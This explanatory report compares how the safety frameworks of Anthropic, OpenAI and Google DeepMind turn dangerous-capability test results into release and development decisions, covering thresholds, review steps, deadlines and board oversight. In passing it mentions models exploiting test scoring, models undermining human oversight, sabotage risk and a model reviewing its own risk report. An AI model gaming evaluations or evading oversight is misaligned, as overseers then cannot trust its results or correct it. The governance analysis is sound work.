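# Escalation Steps and Review Periods in the Safety Frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

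## How a safety framework turns a test result into a decision

A safety framework is a document that describes how an AI developer tests its models for dangerous abilities, what safeguards it will apply, and how it decides what to do when a test result is worrying. The dangers are severe. A model might help someone with an ordinary science degree build a biological weapon, make large cyberattacks much easier to carry out, or do so much of the work of AI research that progress becomes too fast for anyone to manage.

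In most frameworks, the company describes in advance a level of ability, called a capability threshold, at which it would need stronger safeguards or a new decision, and then tests its models against that description. Some safeguards limit what people can do with a model. Others protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, proposed the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine contained capability thresholds, and nine contained conditions under which the company would hold back a release.

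Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Also in May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. The early frameworks focused on future risks, so how many days a decision might take was not yet pressing. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented Google DeepMind's first version as preparation for risks "beyond those posed by present-day models".

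The three companies have since revised their frameworks at very different rates, as shown by the version histories that Anthropic (2026) and Google DeepMind keep on their websites.

| Company | Framework | First version | Versions in between | Current version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 (19 September 2023) | 2.0 (15 October 2024), 2.1 (31 March 2025), 2.2 (14 May 2025), 3.0 (24 February 2026), 3.1 (2 April 2026), 3.2 (29 April 2026), 3.3 (26 May 2026) | 3.4 (8 July 2026) |
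| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | none | 2 (15 April 2025); rewrite announced in August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 (17 May 2024) | 2.0 (4 February 2025), 3.0 (22 September 2025) | 3.1 (17 April 2026) |

Anthropic issued five versions of its safety framework in 2026, and the February one was a complete rewrite. OpenAI has kept the same *Preparedness Framework* (2025) since April 2025. Comparisons of the frameworks go out of date quickly. METR's, from December 2025, uses Anthropic's version 2.2 and Google DeepMind's version 3.0, which both companies have since replaced.

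The frameworks began as voluntary policies, and the first sentence of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still describes it as a "voluntary framework". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the company frameworks have since served as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The Californian law requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. A company may meet such duties in a separate document. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian and European rules and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its internal practice. Anthropic also uses other documents to handle legal requirements that go beyond its policy. Readers may therefore need two documents to learn both what a company has promised and what a regulator can enforce.

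### The links of the chain

Between a test and a change in what the company does lie several steps. The companies name and combine them differently, but five recur.

The process starts with a *finding*, which is a test result or other evidence suggesting that a model may have reached a threshold. A company can arrange to get findings early. For example, under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company sets "alert thresholds" meant to flag when a model may reach the dangerous level before the next full assessment. Google DeepMind may also use evidence other than tests, such as the pace of its own research, to judge whether its models are speeding up AI research.

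A *determination* is the company's formal judgement that the model has, or has not, reached the threshold. The company must interpret a finding before making a determination, because test scores can mislead. A high score may reflect a faulty test or questions that appeared in the model's training data, while a low score may mean that the testers failed to draw out what the model can do.

Specialists or a committee then make a *recommendation* about what to do. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) describes options ranging from approving a release to requesting stronger protections or further evaluation. A request for further evaluation returns the matter to an earlier step, so some steps may be repeated.

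The *decision* belongs to whoever has the authority to release the model, restrict it, add safeguards or stop work on it. All three companies keep that authority internal, but each gives it to different people.

The last step is *oversight*, usually by the board of directors or one of its committees. This step delays the company's action only if the board must consent rather than just receive a report, because the company then has to wait for the board to meet.

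In an invented example, a company called Larkfield finishes its regular tests on 2 March, and one model scores far higher than expected on questions about dangerous viruses. Staff rerun the tests, consult two outside virologists and conclude on 16 March that the model has reached Larkfield's threshold for biology. An internal committee takes eight days to recommend tighter filters and a smaller circle of staff with access. The chief executive asks what the filters will cost before deciding on 3 April. The board's risk committee, which meets four times a year, takes the matter up on 14 May. Apart from the wait for the board, no single step looks slow, but the decision comes 32 days after the tests finished and the board committee's review comes 73 days after.

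The two weeks of checking at the start are realistic. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes one of METR's own evaluations as about a thousand runs, which in theory take a day. In practice the process takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, some tasks need repair, and several people have to check suspicious runs for cases where the model exploited the scoring instead of doing the work.

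### Five rules about time that are easy to confuse

A framework can set no time limit for the decision even if it specifies periods of days or months for other steps.

The *interval between evaluations* sets how often a company tests its models. If Larkfield tests every three months, its model may have had the ability for most of the winter before anyone noticed. The interval does not affect what happens after 2 March. Companies treat these intervals as binding, at least to the extent that they report missing one. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month interval ran out. It said the extra days had improved the evaluations, and it lengthened the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. This is a fair argument for taking time over a test, but it also shows how easily a company can change a limit it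 has set for itself.

A *decision deadline* limits the time between a finding or a determination and the decision about what to do. Its effect depends on which event starts the clock. If Larkfield had a 21-day deadline counted from the finding, the chief executive's decision on 3 April would be eleven days late. If the deadline were counted from the determination on 16 March, the decision would come with three days to spare, and staff could have spent another month on their checks without breaking the rule. METR's comparison sorts the contents of the twelve frameworks into nine common elements, which include the timing of evaluations but not the time allowed for a decision.

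Many texts set a deadline with an adverb instead of a number. Anthropic periodically publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models. After the responsible officers approve a report, they must share it "promptly" with the board. The word conveys urgency, but an outsider could not tell on which day the company had missed the deadline.

A *publication deadline* limits how long a company can wait before disclosing something. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that a model in internal use could pose certain risks well beyond those it has already analysed in public. This deadline covers models that the public might otherwise never hear about, but it doesn't set how soon anyone must act on the risk. The 30 days start only once the company has made its determination, so taking longer to make it also delays publication.

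A *waiting period*, unlike a deadline, sets a minimum time that must pass before the company may use a model for a given purpose. For example, Larkfield might have a rule that no new model helps to train its successor until staff have watched it in restricted use for 30 days. A framework could contain both deadlines to guard against delay and waiting periods to guard against haste. The two can conflict if a decision is due before the waiting period has produced the evidence needed to make it.

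The *default rule* determines what may continue and what must stop while a decision is pending. Google DeepMind allows external release of a model that has reached one of its misuse thresholds only after the appropriate governance body has accepted the remaining risk. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards to be in place before deployment for models at its High capability level, and during development as well for models at its Critical level.

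The default rule does more than any of the other four to determine who bears the burden of a delay. If Larkfield may not release its model until the chief executive has decided, each of the 32 days costs the company money, and it has every reason to hurry. If its researchers may go on using the model in the meantime, the delay costs Larkfield very little, and any danger from that use continues throughout. The same procedure, with the same people taking the same number of days, can therefore be cautious under one default and lax under the other.

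### Why elapsed time matters

A month's deliberation matters more because AI models change quickly. The most widely used measure of their pace is the *time horizon*, which METR introduced in 2025. METR pays skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time the professionals took. The model's time horizon is the human task time at which the curve passes through 50 per cent. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

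METR explains that a two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the model can work alone, and that AI models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success, which much real work lacks, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model can do any two-hour piece of office work.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

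At that rate, the horizon of the best models multiplies by 2 to the power of *m*/3.6 over *m* months. It grows by a factor of about 1.2 in Larkfield's 32 days and about 1.6 in the 73 days until its board takes up the matter. The factor is 1.8 for three months, 3.2 for six months and about 10 for a full year. At the older doubling time of seven months, the factor for six months was 1.8. A company that tested every six months then and every three months now would see roughly the same growth between tests.

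The calculation describes the best models at successive dates, while the model under review at Larkfield stays as it was on 2 March unless someone trains it further. By the time the board meets, the company may have a stronger model in training, and the board's evidence will describe that model's predecessor. If researchers have used the first model to help build the next, it will have shaped its successor before the board decides. Time horizons also don't measure danger. They provide little direct information about biology, and doubling the horizon does not double the risk.

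The trend looks fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including attempts at which people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons of individual models were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is what matters for the question of delay, but the reanalysis could not rule out that METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would bias it.

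METR says in the full title of its November update that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In May 2026, it had already warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Longer tasks take longer to write and to time with human professionals. Companies thus have fewer months between model generations, and they need more of that time to establish what a model can do before anyone can recommend or decide anything.

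## When a test result counts as crossing a threshold

None of the three companies promises in its framework to publish the date when its staff first saw a worrying result, so it is hard to tell whether the company delayed in deciding if that result crossed a threshold.

### The wording of the thresholds

OpenAI divides dangerous abilities into two levels. A model at the High level would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical level would create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI describes both levels for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity, and for AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research.

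| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, High | Remove the bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks, for example by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities automatically | Meet its High security standard, guard against misuse before external release, and guard against the model's own harmful behaviour before large-scale internal use |
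| Cybersecurity, Critical | Find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Self-improvement, High | Help as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer assigned to every OpenAI researcher would have helped in 2024 | Meet its High security standard |
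| Self-improvement, Critical | Fully automate AI research, as shown by either of two indicators | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

These thresholds describe effects in the world, which a test can only approximate. A tester can count the practice networks that a model breaks into, but someone has to judge whether those networks resemble "reasonably hardened targets". The High level for self-improvement is even harder to test. OpenAI has to compare the help its researchers get today with the help a hypothetical assistant would have given them in 2024, and careful people could disagree about that comparison even with the same evidence.

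Google DeepMind builds its framework around Critical Capability Levels, which describe the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in particular ways. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. So far it has defined one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for models that might evade human oversight. The framework's wording is looser than OpenAI's. A model reaches the critical level for cybersecurity if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm on a severe scale. Uplift means help beyond what attackers could get without generative AI, and the company puts no number on how much is sufficient. Its top level for AI research is more concrete, requiring that a model can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable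 cost.

Anthropic once used a threshold that anyone with the results could have checked. Its 2023 policy set this threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. The company would give the model a set of tasks that each take an expert about two to eight hours. The model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it crossed the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

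In October 2024 Anthropic replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. It explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or raise concerns too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. In the current policy, Anthropic goes further and concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. These are good reasons, since a model can pass an outdated test without being dangerous. But an argument has no natural end, so it can take staff longer than a calculation, which they can finish in an afternoon.

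### OpenAI's lagging indicator

OpenAI will treat a model as Critical for self-improvement if either of two indicators applies. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a measured speed-up. The model must produce a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in one-fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and must do so "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about 20 weeks for the same step in 2024.

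The framework does not define "several". At this pace, OpenAI would complete a generation every four weeks and progress five times as fast as in 2024. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would complete three generations, with about 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate. If it means six, OpenAI would complete six generations, with two and a half years of progress at that rate. This indicator would require OpenAI to halt development only after that period, when the model to be halted would be several generations beyond the one that started the acceleration.

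Evaluators would also struggle to keep up. One METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, which is a quarter to a half of the time before the next generation would arrive.

One argument for waiting is that a single fast generation might come from a lucky idea or a large purchase of chips, and a halt is too drastic to impose after one good month. OpenAI can also act on the leading indicator without waiting for the lagging one, and it promises extra safeguards during development for models that it forecasts will reach the Critical level. But OpenAI specifies no test for "superhuman". In a disagreement inside the company, those who wanted to act would have to rely on their judgement against colleagues who could point to a measurable standard that the model had not yet met.

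Google DeepMind has a similar backward-looking threshold. A model reaches the company's acceleration level if it "has been used" to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. The company does not specify how much faster progress must be or for how long, so it could decide that a model has reached this level sooner than OpenAI could under its lagging indicator, or much later. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research also covers acceleration that the company expects but has not observed.

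### How often the companies must test

In its first policy, Anthropic committed to testing for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that would have been needed to train an equally capable model without any improvement in training methods. Anthropic also had to test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

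Anthropic paired the fourfold interval with a safety buffer. It designed its tests to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the level of concern. If a model narrowly avoided the warning in one round, its effective compute would have grown by a factor of four by the next. That is less than six, so the next round would give the warning before the model reached the level of concern. The remaining factor of 1.5 left room to continue training while staff ran the tests.

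In practice, Anthropic could not measure the buffer that well. The three-day overrun was probably the least serious of the lapses it disclosed in October 2024. The company also reported that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and Anthropic said its methods could not yet predict such a buffer with confidence. It judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk.

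These gaps support Anthropic's case for the six-month interval. A test that leaves out step-by-step reasoning can make a model look weaker than it is, even if it is run on time. The longer interval could leave a new ability unnoticed for twice as long, but the fourfold trigger stayed in place and would have prompted earlier testing after large jumps.

Version 3.4 no longer sets an interval for evaluations. The nearest equivalent is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months with evaluation results for each model it covers. Each report covers the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If a model entered internal use just after that date, about seven months could pass before a report covered it, unless Anthropic determined sooner that the model posed significantly greater risks.

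Anthropic must include an internal model in a Risk Report only if it has determined that the model could pose certain risks well beyond those of models in earlier reports. It must always treat models that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research as meeting this condition, which limits its discretion where the risk is probably greatest. For other internal models, Anthropic has to report evaluation results only after it has judged that the model meets the condition, a judgement that those results would normally inform.

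OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie testing mainly to releases. OpenAI runs its automated tests on every covered model before deployment, and it also covers internal-use AI agents that substantially advance the frontier. Google DeepMind must complete a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. For later versions, it typically runs a shorter check after each new round of post-training (refinement after the main training run) to decide whether another full assessment is necessary.

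Testing before release makes sense when the danger comes from outside users, because they cannot misuse a model until they have access to it. It works less well when the danger is that a model speeds up the company's own research, because the speedup can begin months before release. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both allow for earlier tests, but neither sets a date for them. OpenAI will select a version to test during development if its forecasts justify it, and Google DeepMind assesses risk throughout development "as appropriate".

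### Who makes the determination, and how quickly

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Staff first run automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance to suggest that the model may have reached a capability threshold. They send the results to the group in a Capabilities Report. The group can then decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve outside experts or laboratory studies.

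The group does not have to conclude that a model has crossed the real threshold just because it scored above the indicative one. OpenAI calls for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. This protects the company from being misled by a faulty test, but OpenAI sets no limit on how long a deep dive may take or how many the group may request. The group can fast-track a report if a severe risk develops rapidly, but OpenAI does not state a number of days for that either.

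Google DeepMind does not say who determines whether a model has reached a capability level. Its staff run "early warning evaluations" to measure how close the model is to the level. If the model reaches an alert threshold, they analyse the risk, with internal and outside experts as needed. An "appropriate governance function" must later decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If staff conclude that the model is still far from the capability level and the risk remains acceptable, the company may adjust the alert threshold. This is a reasonable way to correct a threshold that triggers too early, but the framework contains no numerical alert thresholds, so an outsider could not use it to tell whether one had changed.

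At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. For a time they also had a target date, set in both the October 2024 policy and the version in force in May 2025. Under the later version, Anthropic was to finish testing and reach a decision "ideally" within about a month after a model became "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. A model met that description after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements.

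The target period usefully began before the full tests, so any extra time staff spent on checks left less for the decision-makers. But the words "ideally" and "about" weakened the target, because Anthropic could have taken two months without clearly breaking its policy. Version 3.4 contains no such target.

| Policy | When testing falls due | Who makes the determination | Time limit from result to determination |
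|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (2023) | After every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | No named person | None |
| Anthropic 2.0 and 2.2 (2024–25) | After a fourfold increase or six months of improvements | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | None, but a target of about a month for testing and decision together |
| Anthropic 3.4 (2026) | No interval; Risk Report every three to six months | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who approve the Risk Report | None |
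| OpenAI 2 (2025) | Before deployment | Safety Advisory Group | None |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 (2026) | Before a new frontier model's first external release, with shorter checks on later versions | No named person or body | None |

The missing time limit mattered less in the first version of Anthropic's framework. If a model triggered a warning and the next level of protection was not ready, Anthropic had to pause training while it analysed the risk, so a slow analysis would have delayed the company's own work.

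### Acting before the answer is known

A company can also deal with uncertainty by making a *precautionary determination*, which means applying the safeguards for a threshold because it cannot rule out that the model has reached it. This reverses the burden of proof, so staff must show that the model is safely below the threshold for the company to forgo those safeguards.

In October 2024, Anthropic adopted a rule that if it could not show that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" it. In a footnote, Anthropic said there might be a long period in which a model was not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company could not rule out that the model had reached it.

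That period came in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. The threshold concerned models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Models that reached it required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, one step above those Anthropic had used until then. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some of the relevant tests. Some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 safeguards, but it released the model under them while it continued the evaluation.

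The company explained that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. A clearly weak model fails most of the tests, and a clearly dangerous one would presumably pass them. A model in between produces mixed results that need more experts and more checks, so investigations tend to be longest for the models where delay matters most.

The safeguards had two parts. Separate AI models monitored conversations with Opus 4 in real time and blocked a narrow range of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic said it also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, including limits on the flow of data out of the systems that stored them and a rule that two people must authorise access. The company accepted that it would sometimes block legitimate questions, and it expected computing costs to rise moderately.

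Anthropic was probably both following its rule and acting proactively, though this is not entirely clear. In its announcement, the company described the step as proactive and said that its policy allowed it to use a higher standard than it was sure it needed. It also said that the higher standard is mandatory when it has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to protect its next most advanced model whether or not it had established the need, and it then could not rule out the need based on the test results.

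The early decision made the precaution practical. If Larkfield had had its tighter filters ready on 2 March, it could have switched them on that day and let the virologists take as long as they needed. Without them, treating the model as dangerous would have meant withholding it until the filters were built. But this approach removes some of the pressure to finish the investigation. Anthropic said it would continue to evaluate Opus 4 and might later remove the safeguards, but gave no date for reaching a conclusion.

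OpenAI took a similar approach to preparation in December 2025, when it announced that it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach the High level for cybersecurity. This went further than its framework, under which OpenAI starts work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even without a formal determination. Planning this way shortens the later steps, but it is a weaker commitment than Anthropic's rule because a company can prepare safeguards without using them.

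Uncertainty is enough to meet one of Google DeepMind's thresholds. A model reaches the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness when its abilities are such that, without further safeguards, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The company also allows a small release to trusted testers without the delay of a full assessment, provided the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold.

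By February 2026 Anthropic was having the same difficulty with automated AI research. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold then in force, but said this was becoming harder to rule out and that doing so relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the model's risk of sabotage, which its policy would have required only if the model had crossed the threshold.

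In both of Anthropic's cases, caution took fairly little work, because the company only had to add safeguards it had already built or write a report. At OpenAI's Critical level, treating a model as over the threshold would mean halting its development, because OpenAI has not yet specified safeguards that would allow the work to continue. A company with mixed test results has much more reason to keep investigating if it would otherwise have to halt development.

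Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy no longer includes the general rule about acting as though a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, Anthropic must discuss in each Risk Report whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds. The threshold for sabotage by AI systems retains some of the earlier caution, since it applies as soon as such sabotage is "plausible". For the other thresholds, the policy does not specify how Anthropic should treat a model if it cannot determine whether the model has crossed them.

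## Anthropic: approval by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer

When test results leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide what the company will do. The RSO is the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an oversight body separate from the board, normally learn of the decision afterwards.

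The two officers exercise this authority mainly when they approve a Risk Report. These reports follow a schedule, so the full procedure runs two to four times a year, and a worrying result does not start it early.

### From draft to approval

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, an ordinary Risk Report goes through four steps. The company's own experts assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues then check it for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report and the comments, and make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and about any resulting deployment or development plans. After approving the report, they must "promptly" share it, their decisions and the internal comments with the board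 and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The drafters may revise the report in response to the comments, but they don't have to. The decision-makers and the board receive the internal comments, so they can see objections that the drafters rejected. The chief executive and the RSO also receive any available comments from outsiders, but the policy does not require them to pass these on to the board.

Anthropic also asked one of its own models to review a draft of its August *Risk Report* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes and opened with a statement of the model's conflict of interest. A check this fast barely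 lengthens the process, but it is hardly independent, since Mythos 5 is one of the main models whose risks the report assesses.

The final approval also leaves room for judgement. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". (A misaligned model is, roughly, one that acts against its developer's intentions.) According to The Next Web, the company thought its own arguments "likely still support" the lower rating but chose the higher one to reflect uncertainty. Anthropic used its discretion cautiously in this case, but the policy would also have allowed the two officers to approve a report with the old rating. The policy has no rule for what happens if the officers disagree.

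Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model, so it can release a model between reports without going through these four steps. The RSO must still approve relevant deployment decisions. Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. But the policy does not require Anthropic to notify the board of such a release or hold a round of internal criticism before it. If Anthropic starts using a riskier model internally between reports, it must review in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still seems reasonable.

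Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic argues that Risk Reports are more likely to be honest and complete because they do not block anything, whatever they conclude. In his essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts this point but objects that the policy contains "no pre-deployment gate mechanism".

Both points seem right to a degree. If an unfavourable conclusion could stop a launch, everyone with a stake in the launch would have a reason to push for a milder one. If it could not, a frank report may appear months after the company has started using the model, when it can influence mostly later decisions. The chief executive and the RSO can still halt a project because of what they read, but no conclusion obliges them to, except in a few situations where Anthropic has committed to delay development.

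Earlier versions of the policy tied the decision more closely to a particular model. Under the procedure quoted in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, staff who thought a model was safely below the thresholds compiled a Capability Report containing their test results, their argument that the model was far enough from each threshold, and their recommendations about deployment. The report then went to the chief executive and the RSO. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised that if a model needed the stronger ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready, it would "act promptly" to bring the risk down to an acceptable level in the meantime.

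The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had final approval in both 2025 and 2026. They used to rule on a case for one model, but they now rule on an assessment that may cover many models, including some that customers have been using for months.

Anthropic still linked to version 3.4 of the policy in mid-November 2026. A news aggregator reported a "version 2.2" in October, but Anthropic's own version history dates that version to May 2025.

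### The Responsible Scaling Officer

The RSO has at least six duties under Anthropic's policy:

- proposing updates to the policy as needed
- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments
- reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources
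- receiving and addressing reports that the company may have broken the policy
- making judgement calls about how to interpret and apply the policy

Of the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties, interpreting the policy's wording has the most influence on timing. Anthropic must publish certain analyses after it "determines" something about a model, and other duties depend on whether a risk is "significantly" greater or an argument played a "major role". Because the officer decides what these words mean in each case, the person responsible for meeting a requirement also has a large say in when it applies.

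As a check on this, the policy lets staff report a possible breach anonymously or under their own names. They can choose between several recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, the options must include a board member. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated reporting procedure that added channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

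Every quarter, the board receives an update on these reports, including those Anthropic could not substantiate. Anthropic must tell the board "promptly" about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The review does not assess whether its decisions were good.

The policy does not name the officer. Anthropic announced in October 2024, in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, that its co-founder and chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, would take over the post from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. Kaplan appears to still hold it. Someone this senior has the standing to stop a project, but may also have helped set the research plans that produced the model under review.

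### What the board and the trust can do

The two officers ordinarily make the decision before it goes to the board and the LTBT. The exception is when Anthropic relies heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that its models add relatively little to the risks that other developers' models already pose.

Suppose terrorists using the models of Larkfield's competitors would have a 2 per cent chance of carrying out a biological attack in the next year, and that this would rise to 2.1 per cent if Larkfield released its model as well. Larkfield might call the total risk alarming and still argue for the release, because it would add only a tenth of a percentage point. The argument could be correct, but every developer could make it in turn, and each would have a reason to overestimate what the others' models can already do.

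If Anthropic determines that systems like its own impose a high level of risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly on the basis of marginal risk, its Risk Report must also cover how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected the assessment, the benefits of continuing, and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must both explicitly approve the Risk Report.

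This is the only point in the chain where overseers can delay a decision by doing nothing. The policy sets no time limit for either body, so the decision could wait as long as the slower one takes. The policy also doesn't specify who judges whether marginal risk played a major role. Presumably the RSO does, as the person who interprets the policy, so the officers may in practice decide whether they need anyone else's consent. An outsider could check their reasoning against the published report, but only after the decision.

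Anthropic has expanded the LTBT's role since the rewrite of February 2026. Version 3.2, which took effect in April, allows the trust to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. It also formally requires regular briefings of the trust on model training, test results, safeguards and risk analyses, so the trustees may know about a worrying model well before they receive a Risk Report. The policy does not specify how often these briefings must happen beyond "regularly". Outside the marginal-risk case, the trust still has no vote on whether a model goes ahead. Changes to the policy need the board's approval but only consultation with the trust.

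Version 3.3 did not change the trust's powers. Before version 3.4, all Anthropic staff with regular clearance received an unredacted copy of the Risk Report. Under version 3.4, at least 200 employees must receive one, and the rest of the regular-clearance staff get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said it made the change because some information could be both important to the risk assessment and too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company.

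The loss is probably modest, since 200 people is still a large group. But Anthropic counts on these employees as a check, and notes in the policy that those who read the unredacted report can raise concerns if the public version leaves out too much. Staff outside the group can no longer fully compare the two reports, and Anthropic does not specify in the policy how it chooses who is in the group. The same version of the policy did improve disclosure to the public, because Anthropic must now identify each redaction in the published report and try to justify it briefly.

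### External review

Anthropic describes external review as an experiment and requires it only when a Risk Report meets two conditions. The first is that the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. The second is that the public version omits so much that readers could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with the conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare that the second condition is met. In other cases, a review takes place if the Trust asks for one or the company volunteers.

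Reviewers must understand how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the work and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The people doing the work and their superiors also must not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Anthropic also rules out teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on continuing to work with it and similar companies. Reviewers may publish their criticisms, including of how Anthropic handled the review, as long as they do not disclose confidential information.

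At least one reviewer must see each section of the report, with redactions only where the law requires them or the company needs them to protect its legal rights. Since version 3.4, Anthropic has explicitly allowed different reviewers to take different sections, which makes it easier to find an expert for each. But an argument that a model is safe may combine evidence about its abilities with evidence about how the company monitors it, and a reviewer who sees only one kind of evidence will struggle to judge the argument.

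The reviewers receive the report within a week after the board and the LTBT do, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. On this schedule, their comments appear at most 37 days after the board receives the report. In the ordinary procedure, the chief executive and the RSO have already decided by then. Anthropic partly acknowledges this problem, saying that it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the LTBT consider a report and that it may later require this.

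Reviews have so far taken longer than 30 days to appear. An updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* refers to the February report as it stood on 27 April. METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion about that risk. This criticism would have been more useful before the approval.

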